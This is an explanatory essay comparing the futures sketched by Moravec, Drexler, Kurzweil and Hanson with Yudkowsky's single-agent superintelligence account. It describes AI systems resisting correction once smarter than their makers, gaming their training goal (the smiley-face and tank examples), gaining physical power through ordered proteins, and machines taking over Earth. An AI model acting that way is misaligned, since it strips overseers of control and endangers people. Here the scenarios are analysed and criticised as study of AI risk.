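# Four futurist alternatives to the lone superintelligence: Moravec, Drexler, Kurzweil and Hanson

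## What was the single-agent account, and what were its rivals?

The single-agent account is the view that one artificial intelligence (AI) with its own goals could improve itself, surpass everyone else and decide the future. It took shape in the 2000s among a few people worried about the long-run dangers of AI, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. Other futures were already in print. Between 1986 and 2008, Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler, Ray Kurzweil and Robin Hanson each described a world with machines more intelligent than humans that did not centre on a lone machine taking control. Moravec expected robots to succeed humanity as its descendants. Drexler feared self-copying machines and the states that would use them. Kurzweil thought people would merge with their technology,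 and Hanson worked out the economics of a society of copied human minds.

### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is an intellect, or a system of intellects, that far exceeds humans in nearly all fields of thought. A machine that outdid the best physicists at physics, the best diplomats at diplomacy, and the best people at most other intellectual work would qualify. A program that can only play chess is not a superintelligence, even if it beats every grandmaster.

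*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which a system repeatedly uses its abilities to improve those same abilities. For example, a program might rewrite its own code so that it learns faster, then use the faster learning to find a further rewrite that the old version would have missed. A single improvement that leads to no others does not count. Usage varies, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even to cases where humans still do almost all of the work. The single-agent account needs the stronger sense, in which the machine can keep improving itself without human help.

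A takeoff is a rapid rise in machine capability. In a *local takeoff*, the rise happens inside one project, which leaves the rest of the world behind. For example, one team's AI might go from the level of a junior programmer to beyond every university on Earth in a month, while the outside economy carries on as before. In a *global takeoff*, the rise is spread across an economy of groups that trade and compete. The Industrial Revolution was a slow event of this kind, because many mills and railways grew together and no single workshop came to control the world.

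Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine and a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Like a liberal state, a singleton may contain people with conflicting aims. The opposite is a *multipolar outcome*, in which many powerful agents or groups persist and none controls the rest.

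An *emulation*, or upload, is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares making one to porting software, or moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without understanding it if she knows the language it was written in. For a brain, the equivalent of that language is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses. An upload of a contract lawyer can therefore draft contracts even though nobody has worked out how lawyers think.

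*Molecular nanotechnology*, as Drexler proposed it, is manufacturing by machines that place molecules in exact positions. For example, a machine small enough to sit on a desk could build a computer from simple chemicals, molecule by molecule.

### The account in five premises

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. They cite the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge for the later name "singularity" (1993).

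*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky's chapter in a volume that Bostrom co-edited, is the text to read for the single-agent account as it stood in the 2000s. Yudkowsky announced it as the "new standard introductory material on Friendly AI", his term for an AI designed to be benevolent. It was meant to replace his earlier *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The argument has five steps.

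1. An AI can improve itself, and each improvement can help it find the next.
2. The gain in capability can stay inside the one project that built the AI.
3. The resulting lead is decisive, because nobody else can catch up with the AI or stop it.
4. The AI's goals need not be humane.
5. Its makers must therefore get those goals right beforehand.

In the draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) begins his account of self-improvement by contrasting AI with people. Humans learn and practise, and one discovery leads to another, but nobody has rewritten the human brain, which produces the discoveries and is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. Similarly, sexual reproduction sped up evolution without changing its basic process of blind mutation and selection. An AI, by contrast, could rewrite its own code from scratch, including the part that does the rewriting.

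Hanson most disputed the premise about a single project, in a 2008 exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) ("foom" is slang for the sudden rise). In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post from late 2008, Yudkowsky held that a well-designed mind needs so little data that a small group of programmers, and later a large store of electronic text, could teach it all it required. A processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and 10<sup>17</sup> in two years, and he thought the argument would hold for a takeoff of either length. One commenter replied that a takeoff visible after its first year would leave the world a year to destroy the machine. A two-year takeoff would therefore require secrecy, or some other protection, that a one-week takeoff would not.

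Yudkowsky thinks people tend to doubt that a lead in intelligence would be decisive because the word makes them picture a clever professor who is bad with money. He uses it to mean what separates humans from other animals, including persuasion and strategy ("Social skills reside in the brain, not the liver"). Early humans had little in the way of claws or armour, and they beat lions by inventing new ways to fight. Chimpanzees, our close relatives, reached the same thresholds a little later and gained no advantage from it.

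Yudkowsky also describes how an AI might quickly gain physical power. If it could work out how proteins fold, it might order custom proteins from laboratories by courier, have somebody mix them, and so obtain a first crude set of molecular machines, all in about a week. For an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, that week would amount to some nineteen thousand years of thought. Yudkowsky admits that he made the story up, and he expects a smarter mind to find a better path. But the single-agent account still needs some fast way to turn thought into physical power, and the one he chooses, molecular nanotechnology, comes from Drexler. A reader who thinks Drexler's machines are impossible, or decades of laboratory work away even for a genius, therefore has reason to think the AI's lead would be less decisive.

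The fourth premise rests on the large number of possible minds. All humans share one brain design and have experienced intelligence only in each other, so they expect any intelligent thing to want roughly what they want. Yudkowsky's example is the pulp magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist never asked why an insect would be attracted to her. An advanced insect might be able to re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin, but a creature that likes hard shells would have no wish to do so. An AI could be at least as alien as the insect. It might harm people without hating them, simply because it had a use for their atoms.

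On this account, the programmers must get the goals right beforehand. They can edit the AI while it is weaker than they are. Once it is much smarter, they can change it only with its consent, and an AI with the wrong goals would have no reason to give it. Testing does not solve the problem either. Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and gestures and then take that happiness as their aim. Yudkowsky objected that the trained machine might also class a microscopic smiley face as a smile. In the laboratory it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would pass every test. Given nanotechnology, it could fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

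Yudkowsky likened this to a story about an army neural network that was meant to spot tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard objected that the analogy does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general, and he had already proposed a newer design in which people's expressed agreement corrects the machine's idea of happiness. The tank story may well be apocryphal, as Yudkowsky concedes, but his point requires only that the world after training differ from the world during training in some way the programmers failed to notice. Hibbard's revision at least addresses the right problem by keeping people as judges, though they might not be able to keep judging a machine much cleverer than themselves.

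Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection, not to adopt its programmers' politics. He hoped it would set up better rules for the world and then fade into the background. Hanson replied that the AI would still have its builder's values, even if the builder valued what everyone would choose, and that many people would treat an attempt to put such a machine in charge as an act of war.

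Yudkowsky called sharp jumps in intelligence likely but refused to give a narrow range of odds. He argued that a plan made for slow-growing AI fails completely if a jump comes, while preparing for a jump does little harm if none comes.

Bostrom's position is looser, though the two are easily confused. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and now to international bodies. A world republic that developed out of the United Nations would prove him right, even if no self-improving machine were involved. The two views overlap when one agency gains a decisive lead through AI or molecular nanotechnology and uses it to keep everyone else from catching up. Bostrom cites Drexler for that case too.

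### The four writers

Hans Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked on machines that could see and navigate their surroundings. His main books are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). "Mind children" is his term for intelligent machines, regarded as humanity's offspring and heirs.

Eric Drexler trained as an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he introduced the general public to molecular nanotechnology and warned about machines that copy themselves. He made the technical case for nanotechnology in *Nanosystems* (1992). AI has a smaller part in his view of the future than in those of the other three, but not a negligible one.

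Ray Kurzweil is an inventor and businessman known for a reading machine for the blind and for electronic keyboards. He reached by far the largest audience of the four with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

Robin Hanson had done nine years of AI research by the time he wrote the short essay *If Uploads Come First*, and he went on to become an economist at George Mason University. Much later, he expanded the essay's argument into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), using "em" as his word for an emulation.

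Calling the four alternatives rivals of the single-agent account is a little misleading, because most of these books came out before Yudkowsky's chapter, and only Hanson argued with him step by step.

### A small world

The writers had close ties to one another and to proponents of the rival single-agent account. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* and later supervised Drexler's doctorate. Moravec (1986) reviewed the same book in the October issue of *Technology Review*. Hanson's 1994 essay appeared in *Extropy*, the magazine of the Extropians, a mostly American and strongly libertarian circle who expected technology to end ageing and most other limits on human life. Hanson thanks Moravec, Vinge and Max More, the philosopher who co-founded the magazine, for comments on his drafts, and says that many of the conversations behind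 the essay took place on the Extropians mailing list. To fit an uploaded mind into a body seven millimetres tall, he uses a computer from Drexler's *Nanosystems*.

The same names turn up on the other side. Yudkowsky thanks Hanson and Bostrom for criticism of his chapter. He also thanks Keith Henson, whom Hanson had thanked twelve years earlier. Kurzweil stood somewhat apart, and neither list of thanks includes him, though he had known Minsky since his teens.

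The four writers' agreement that molecular manufacturing was feasible is weak evidence, because they didn't reach that conclusion independently. Drexler made the case, and his friends and readers built on it. Their disagreements are more informative, since they had read much the same things and still reached different conclusions. Hanson thought designing a mind from scratch might be so hard that copied brains would come first. Yudkowsky, who took the idea of scanning a brain from Moravec's *Mind Children*, thought this very unlikely. He argued that anyone able to scan and run a brain in such detail would already have more computing power, and probably more knowledge of the mind, than it takes to build an AI. Which of them is right depends on how far people can copy a thing without understanding it, and neither could settle that by argument.

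### Six questions

Laid side by side, the pictures differ on six points.

1. What do the minds consist of? A program written from scratch has whatever goals its makers gave it, on purpose or by accident. A copied brain arrives with a person's affections and grudges already in place.
2. How many are there? A lone superintelligence has nobody it must bargain with. Hanson imagined billions of copies of a few dozen people, who would compete for work and pay off loans.
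3. How fast does the change come? Over decades there is time for laws and second attempts. In a week there is time for neither.
4. Who holds power? It could be the AI itself, or a state that got to some technology first. In Hanson's economy it could also be whoever owns shares, so that people who can no longer earn a wage might still grow rich.
5. What goes wrong? Yudkowsky feared a mistake in the goals of one machine. A weapon that works exactly as its owner intended is a different kind of disaster, and so is a labour market in which wages sink to the cost of staying alive.
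6. What should anyone do about it? If the first AI settles everything, the work falls to the few engineers who build it. If the change runs through a whole economy, then treaties, property law and savings come into it, and far more people have a part to play.

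## Why did Moravec welcome robots as humanity's descendants?

Moravec welcomed intelligent robots because he regarded them as humanity's children. He expected them to outdo people at every job by about 2040 and eventually to replace humans entirely. He thought people should be pleased about this, as good parents would be.

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an adaptation of *Mind Children*, begins with DNA. Each human body grows under the control of about a billion bits of genetic information, accumulated over three billion years of blind evolution. Animals that learn can acquire new behaviour without waiting for a new body to evolve, and language lets one person's discovery reach everyone else. Through culture, people now develop in years the kinds of techniques that took biological evolution millions of years. Moravec predicted that once people build minds as capable as their own, culture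 will no longer need genes, and each generation of machines will design a smarter one. He expected this recursive self-improvement to happen across a whole civilisation, rather than inside one project as in the single-agent account.

### How much computing does a brain do?

To predict when this would happen, Moravec had to estimate how powerful a computer must be to do a brain's work. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and his own field, robot vision, had programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998) explains his reasoning in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

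1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the whole brain therefore takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

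Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step, scaling up from the retina to the brain. In the 1989 text, Moravec noted that the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so two reasonable ways of scaling up the same retina differ by a factor of a hundred. He chose a "compromise factor" of 10,000 and got 10<sup>13</sup>. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 magazine article, he compared the brain's weight with that of only the thin layer of the retina that processes the image. This gave a ratio of 75,000, which rounds to the same 100 million MIPS. The agreement is less reassuring because he gives the retina as under a centimetre square in the 1998 paper and about two centimetres across in the article.

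A different objection, from the science-education website Serendip Studio, is that Moravec counted the instructions for only one of the retina's many tasks. If the retina does other useful work at the same time, 1,000 MIPS is too low, and so is the estimate for the whole brain that he based on it. The rest of the brain may also work differently from the retina. Much of it learns, for example. In 1998 nobody had a program that did the job of a piece of cortex, so Moravec could not check his estimate against one.

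Moravec also admitted that his total allows each neuron only about 1,000 instructions a second, which is probably too few to simulate a cell that can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together, so his figure is an estimate of the hardware that would be enough if someone had already solved the software problem.

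Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But with the 1989 estimate of 10 million MIPS, Kasparov would be applying about a third, and no independent measurement rules out either fraction. The check therefore shows little more than that the brain estimate isn't absurdly low.

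Moravec's dates don't depend much on the exact figure. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the forecast less than seven years too early. He found that the price of computation had fallen about a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, and by the late 1990s he thought performance was doubling yearly. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

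He used the same outlook to explain AI's slow start. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI project's machines stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers used the savings to buy cheaper computers and more of them. On this view, the field had spent thirty years trying to reproduce human thought on computers only powerful enough to match an insect.

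### Moravec's paradox

Early AI programs proved theorems and played good checkers. But when researchers attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers around 1970, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Moravec had the same trouble. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile, he told the science-fiction writer Charles Platt that his 1979 robot needed five hours to travel 90 feet and got there three times out of four.

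Machines find reasoning easy but seeing and moving hard, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) explains it by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things superbly, and we barely notice. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. People are bad at it in absolute terms, but nothing else did it better until computers arrived.

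In the 1998 paper, Moravec compared advancing computers to a flood. It had already covered the lowlands of arithmetic and memorisation, and had now reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the peaks of movement, hand-eye coordination and social life within another half century.

### Four generations of robots

Because perception was the hard part, Moravec thought the quickest way to build a full mind was to build robots that gained abilities in the same order as animals had. He planned four generations of "universal robots", which could be programmed to do many different jobs, as a personal computer can. The dates below come from the 1993 essay, and the 1999 article gives larger figures for computing power.

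| Generation | Dates | Power in 1993 plan (MIPS) | Power in 1999 plan (MIPS) | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 (reptile) | 5,000 (lizard) | Moves around and handles objects under a fixed program |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 (mammal) | 100,000 (mouse) | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million (primate) | 5 million (monkey) | Rehearses actions in a simulated world |
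| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3 million (human) | 100 million (human) | Reasons and understands language |

The figure of 3 million is probably a slip. It is below Moravec's estimate for the brain at the time, and a later version of the essay, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), gives 30 million.

Moravec said a first-generation kitchen robot would follow its instructions exactly and have the personality of a washing machine. If the counter was too small for one step of a recipe, the robot's owner would need new software. A second-generation robot would try alternatives until one worked, because separate programs would reward success and punish collisions or breakages. A third-generation robot would first practise the recipe hundreds of times in an internal model of the kitchen. A fourth-generation robot, if told that the bath was running, would work out that the tub would overflow and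 go to turn off the tap. It would also accept orders as general as "make a smarter robot", and from then on the machines would design their own successors.

### How the dates have held up

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) traces how his estimates of the brain's computing power changed. In 1974 he put it at 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a computer in about ten years, but no such effort came. By the mid-1980s he had raised the estimate to 10<sup>13</sup> and expected a $10,000 machine to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the late 1990s he raised it to 10<sup>14</sup> and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030. His estimate had risen a hundredfold, but his date for an affordable machine hardly moved after the 1980s because computing was getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

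His hardware forecasts have been more accurate than most forecasts from the 1990s. The 1989 text implied that a supercomputer would reach 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second around 2010, and several had passed that mark by the early 2000s. In 2025, a graphics card for home computers reached about 10<sup>14</sup> arithmetic operations a second at a list price of around $2,000. That comparison is generous to him, because a graphics card does many simple sums in parallel and can't run every program at that speed.

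In 1999 Moravec expected that by about 2010 there would be broadly competent robots, the size of people and able to do almost any simple chore. He had said that the first mass product would probably be a small vacuum cleaner that found its own way around and emptied its dust at a dock. iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002, and later models do roughly that. The all-purpose household robot did not arrive in 2010 or in 2020, although computers powerful enough for it did. The Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes Moravec's updated figure, which puts personal computers in 2008 about level with a 0.1-gram brain. He equates that with a goldfish, and it is a little more power than his lizard-like robot needed.

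Moravec had said in the same article that it would count against him if robots still lacked skills once they had computers powerful enough for them. The last twenty years provide some evidence of this kind, though it points more to slow software than to a permanent barrier. In 1995, for example, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle crossed the United States and drove itself more than 95 percent of the way with a 25-MIPS laptop. Automating the last few percent took another 25 years and vastly more computing. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020.

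He was also wrong about which research would lead. He expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems and the imitation of nervous systems to be very slow. Instead, artificial neural networks trained largely on text learned to hold a conversation, a skill he had ranked among the hardest for machines, before any robot could reliably tidy a house. But he foresaw how such systems would reach their users. His 1998 paper described big computers processing large training sets under human supervision, with copies of the result going out to many smaller machines.

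### A long retirement

Moravec forecast that nobody would earn a wage once robots did everything better than people. In his 1993 essay, displaced workers at first sell services such as entertainment to people who still work in farming and manufacturing. But as robots take over those industries too, fewer and fewer people have money to spend on services, and robots don't buy them. In the extreme case, warehouses fill with goods that nobody can afford.

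Moravec thought voters would fix this by taxing the automated companies and paying everyone a pension. The United States could do it through social security, by gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He liked calling it a pension because it would pay for the long retirement of "the entire original-model human race". He argued that people would take to idleness, since our hunter-gatherer ancestors often worked only a few hours at a time, and citizens of rich Gulf states seem content to live on oil money.

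To keep the companies paying, Moravec proposed building the law into them. Powerful modules would make a company's plans, but much simpler ones would determine which outcomes it pursued, and humans could write human rights and competition law into those simpler modules. The company's goals would then give it no reason to cheat. If one went wrong anyway, the others would be required to cut it off or attack it, and companies that grew too large would have to split. Like Yudkowsky, Moravec wanted people to set the machines' goals in advance, but he expected a period of tuning, with many companies watching each other, so one mistake would not determine the whole outcome.

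Platt objected that the system still looked unstable, even with a second set of rules to catch companies that broke the first. Moravec agreed, and said that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. The essay also says that companies competing for customers would build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". This makes the problem worse, because human control rests on the vote, and a company that can steer shoppers can presumably steer voters too. Moravec doesn't explain what would stop companies from doing so.

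### Moving a mind into a machine

People who wanted more than a comfortable retirement could become machines. Moravec thought this too dangerous to allow on Earth. Under his compromise, anyone who did so would give up legal standing as a human, along with the pension and the vote, and leave the planet with enough money to settle in space.

Moravec described the operation in *Mind Children* and again in the 1989 adaptation. You lie fully conscious on an operating table while a robot surgeon places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on your brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that copies what this layer does. To test the program, you hold down a button that makes electrodes feed its output to the neighbouring tissue in place of the layer's own signals. If you notice no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the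 layer and moves down to the next. Eventually your skull is empty and your body dies, and a moment later you open your eyes in a new body of your choice.

Moravec uses the story to argue that a person is a pattern of activity that can survive a change of material. You never lose consciousness or even your train of thought, so there is no step at which it seems right to say that you have died.

But the button is a poor test. If the program sends the right signals to the rest of your brain, you will say that you feel no difference, even if something has gone missing from your experience. The test can show that the program works, but not that a working program is enough to preserve you, so someone who doubts this beforehand has no reason to change her mind.

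Another difficulty, which Moravec pointed out, is that the finished program could run in two machines at once. Both copies would remember the operation and claim to be you, but they would soon be living separate lives. Moravec accepted this and expected minds to go further, swapping memories and skills until most of what you remembered had happened to other people. The idea of a separate person would then lose its present meaning, so the operation offers something less than ordinary immortality.

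The procedure would also need a bigger computer than the one in Moravec's forecast. The surgeon compares the program's signals with the brain's until they match almost perfectly, but a computer with the estimated 100 million MIPS probably has too little power to simulate individual neurons.

### Beyond Earth

In Moravec's scenario, the companies that pay humans' pensions also create the competitors that end their retirement. Land and taxes on Earth are expensive, so firms move their research and heavy industry into space. Sometimes a parent firm fails and leaves a working, intelligent research station with no owner. Moravec called these ownerless stations and the humans who had emigrated "Exes". Exes redesign themselves freely and can remove any laws their makers built in. They trade and cooperate, and he expected a good reputation to be valuable among immortals with long memories. But if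 an Ex falls behind its neighbours, one of them is likely to use it as raw material.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) predicts that as empty territory runs out, success in this competition will depend on using matter more efficiently, until every bit of activity in the inhabited universe is a useful computation. He estimates that simulating a human with a body and surroundings takes about 10<sup>18</sup> bits, so a city of a million takes 10<sup>24</sup>. If each bit took 100 atoms to store, the solar system's 10<sup>56</sup> atoms would have room for 10<sup>30</sup> such cities.

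The minds in this universe would earn their computing time in something like a free market, and uploaded humans would do badly in it. A human mind needs a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane, and it would move among the native programs like someone in a deep diving suit among dolphins. To keep up, it would drop the simulated body, then buy replacements for its mental parts one at a time, and end up as something that is "in no sense" human. (Hanson's economy of copied minds has similar competition and a more careful account of wages.)

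Moravec did not think the people who stayed on Earth would last either. He expected that the machines in space would eventually want the planet, and he told Platt that the takeover would be "swift and painless". As consolation, he thought the new minds would be curious about their ancestors and would re-create human history in simulation many times.

Moravec's future has a huge number of minds and a slow start, with decades of law and taxation along the way, so it shares almost none of the features of the single-agent account. Yet biological humans meet much the same end that Yudkowsky feared, because they are in the way of a stronger mind that has a use for their atoms. Moravec and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether to object to that outcome.

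### Are they our children?

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec calls robots our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form". He says we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute.

1. Intelligent machines will carry on our culture, including our knowledge, skills and values.
2. Whatever carries on our culture is our offspring, even if it shares none of our genes.
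3. Parents lose nothing that matters when their offspring surpass them and take their place.

There is a reasonable case for calling robots our offspring. Adopted children are their parents' children without inheriting their DNA, and most of what a modern person knows came from other people rather than her DNA. If she taught a machine everything she would have taught a daughter, it would be odd to call the machine a stranger just because it was made of silicon.

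The claim about parents is weaker, because ordinary children don't displace their parents, who grow old and die anyway. Humanity as a whole need not grow old, since each generation has children of its own. Moravec's robots would replace people who could have gone on living and grandchildren who would have been born. He replied to Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation means the extinction of the last. But if human beings have no more human children, they go extinct in the ordinary sense, even if we call the robots our children.

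Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reports the remark without Weizenbaum's reasons, but presumably he meant that both books rank kinds of beings and treat the disappearance of the lower kind as progress. This is unfair to Moravec in important ways. He hated nobody, wanted everyone to have a pension, and thought people would freely choose each new robot because they liked it. But the objection still has force, because being more intelligent doesn't give anyone a right to someone else's place. When Platt asked about people who don't want this kind of progress, Moravec answered that they would get used to it. He also compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. If the change is inevitable, that may be a reason to make the best of it, but it doesn't show that the change is good.

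The strongest objection is to the first premise, because our heirs could know everything we know and care about none of it. Yudkowsky's machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces might have learned physics from human textbooks and speak perfect English. In that sense it would carry on our culture, but very few people would be proud of it. In *Robot*, Moravec described the children of our minds as machines that will "share our goals and values", which seems to exclude such a machine. So he needs a reason to think that the machines that inherit the future will share them.

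Moravec expected robots to learn from us and customers to choose the pleasant ones. In space, he thought, each mind would keep a rarely changed "constitution" of basic principles, and the ex-humans would probably stay decent because honest traders do better than cheats. But a good reputation matters only among those who can trade. It gives a powerful mind a reason to keep its contracts with other powerful minds, but not to be kind to a retired human with nothing to sell, or to care about music.

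Moravec also argued that in the long run it makes "no ultimate difference" whether our machines go on alone or with uploaded humans beside them. He held that competition forces every survivor to change in directions it didn't choose, until its original heritage has worn away, so the universe will shape both into the same thing. Hanson (2000) copied out this passage in a mailing-list message, *Re: Moravec article available*, and said he especially liked it.

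If this is right, keeping humans around wouldn't preserve human values either, which removes one reason to resist the machines but also the reason to call them our children. Machines built by aliens would be our heirs just as much, because the same competition would turn them into the same thing. Moravec can't claim both that the machines matter to us because they keep our values and that nobody's values survive. The second claim also assumes that competition never stops, but a singleton in Bostrom's sense could stop it and preserve whatever values it started with, good or bad.

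Moravec also had an argument that doesn't depend on seeing robots as our children. He asked Platt whether we really want thousands more years of "the same old human soap opera" when far greater minds could have far more interesting lives. Some present-day advocates of AI succession also welcome successors whether or not they resemble us. But the argument works only if those lives would be good for the minds living them, or at least if someone is there to find them interesting. A universe of efficient computation might contain neither good lives nor anyone to find them interesting. Anyone who accepts Moravec's comparison with children therefore has good reason to find out what the machines will value before handing anything over to them.

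## What dangers did Drexler see in replicators and thinking machines?

Drexler feared that self-copying machines could escape and consume the living world, that thinking machines could displace people, and that states could use both to rule or kill people they no longer needed. Moravec mostly left the outcome to competition among the machines, but Drexler worried at least as much about who would own them. In *Engines of Creation*, he expected trouble from many sources, including hostile governments, laboratory accidents and hackers in basements, yet his remedy began with a single group developing the technology first.

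### Assemblers and replicators

An *assembler* is a molecular machine that follows a program to build things, bringing reactive molecules together in exact positions so that they bond. Drexler's main evidence that such machines are possible is that cells already contain something similar. A ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order given, and the chain folds into a protein. Drexler suggested that engineers first design proteins to serve as parts for crude assemblers, which would then build better assemblers from tougher materials.

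Drexler did not think an assembler could make everything. Freitas and Merkle (2004) note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the phrase "universal assembler" appears only in a section heading of *Engines*, and that Drexler explicitly denies the strongest reading of it. In a conversation with the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2015), he said he had argued less conservatively in *Engines* than in the later, more technical *Nanosystems*.

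A *replicator* is a machine that can build copies of itself from available materials. Drexler imagined one made of about a billion atoms, floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals. If it puts a million atoms in place every second, it finishes a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Both machines then start on new copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion replicators (2<sup>36</sup>).

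Sixty-nine billion of these machines would weigh less than two milligrams. If they kept multiplying at the same rate, they would weigh a tonne about eight hours later, and as much as the Earth about twenty hours after that. Drexler pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before then.

Energy and heat would be problems too. Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first serious attempt to calculate such limits. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he assumes that building a kilogram of replicators from living matter takes about 100 megajoules. On that figure, the last doubling before the population reached a tonne would use 50 gigajoules in 17 minutes, or 50 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat in the bottle.

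The replicators would also need the right elements. Freitas found that existing designs used far more sulphur than living things or rocks contain, so waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower. A better design might need less. Freitas and Merkle add that real machines wear out, which the simple doubling calculation leaves out.

Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, doubts that one machine could both copy itself quickly and live on anything. Bacteria copy themselves quickly, but they depend on other organisms for food. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows very slowly. The speed of bacteria is therefore poor evidence that a machine could do both, though his argument doesn't prove that an engineered replicator would face the same trade-off.

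### Machines that do the designing

Assemblers could build things quickly, but somebody would still have to design what they built. Drexler expected AI to take over much of that work. He separated *technical AI*, which deals with the physical world, from *social AI*, which deals with people. A program could design a better pump using knowledge of pressure and materials, without being able to hold a conversation or pass for human, so Drexler thought arguments over whether machines could truly think like us were irrelevant.

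His favourite example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. In the early 1980s, Lenat used it to design fleets for a naval-warfare game and won a national tournament with them two years running. Lenat reckoned that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit.

Drexler thought that automated engineers built from molecular parts might eventually work a million times faster than people. They could also design better computers and AI. This is recursive self-improvement, but in Drexler's account people own the design systems and give them problems to solve. He didn't assume that the process would take place inside one artificial mind with its own goals.

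The comparison with human engineers overstates how fast an automated engineer could work. A program can run a million times faster than a person, but experiments can't always be sped up to match. If a new material must sit for a year to show whether it cracks, the automated engineer must wait a year too, unless its simulations are good enough to replace the test. Drexler's argument relied heavily on simulation, and on fast molecular machinery to do the remaining experiments.

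### Three dangers

Drexler became famous for warning about runaway replicators. He described artificial "plants" that crowd out real ones with leaves no creature can eat, and tough artificial "bacteria" that spread on the wind and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People came to call this *grey goo*, though the machines need not be grey, intelligent or hostile. They only have to survive and copy themselves better than the living things around them, as a weed does. Drexler thought engineers could easily avoid making such a thing by accident if they built replicators that depend on a special synthetic "vitamin", stop after a fixed number of copies, or fail when their instructions change. These precautions would not stop someone from building a dangerous replicator on purpose.

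Drexler feared that AI systems could also displace humanity, by outcompeting people at the activities that their power depends on. Moravec made a similar forecast but welcomed the outcome. Drexler hoped that AI systems could keep other AI systems in check, as courts restrain governments and police restrain criminals. His argument is little more than an analogy. Courts and police forces consist of people with abilities similar to those of the people they restrain, whereas people might not understand what the AI systems protecting them were doing.

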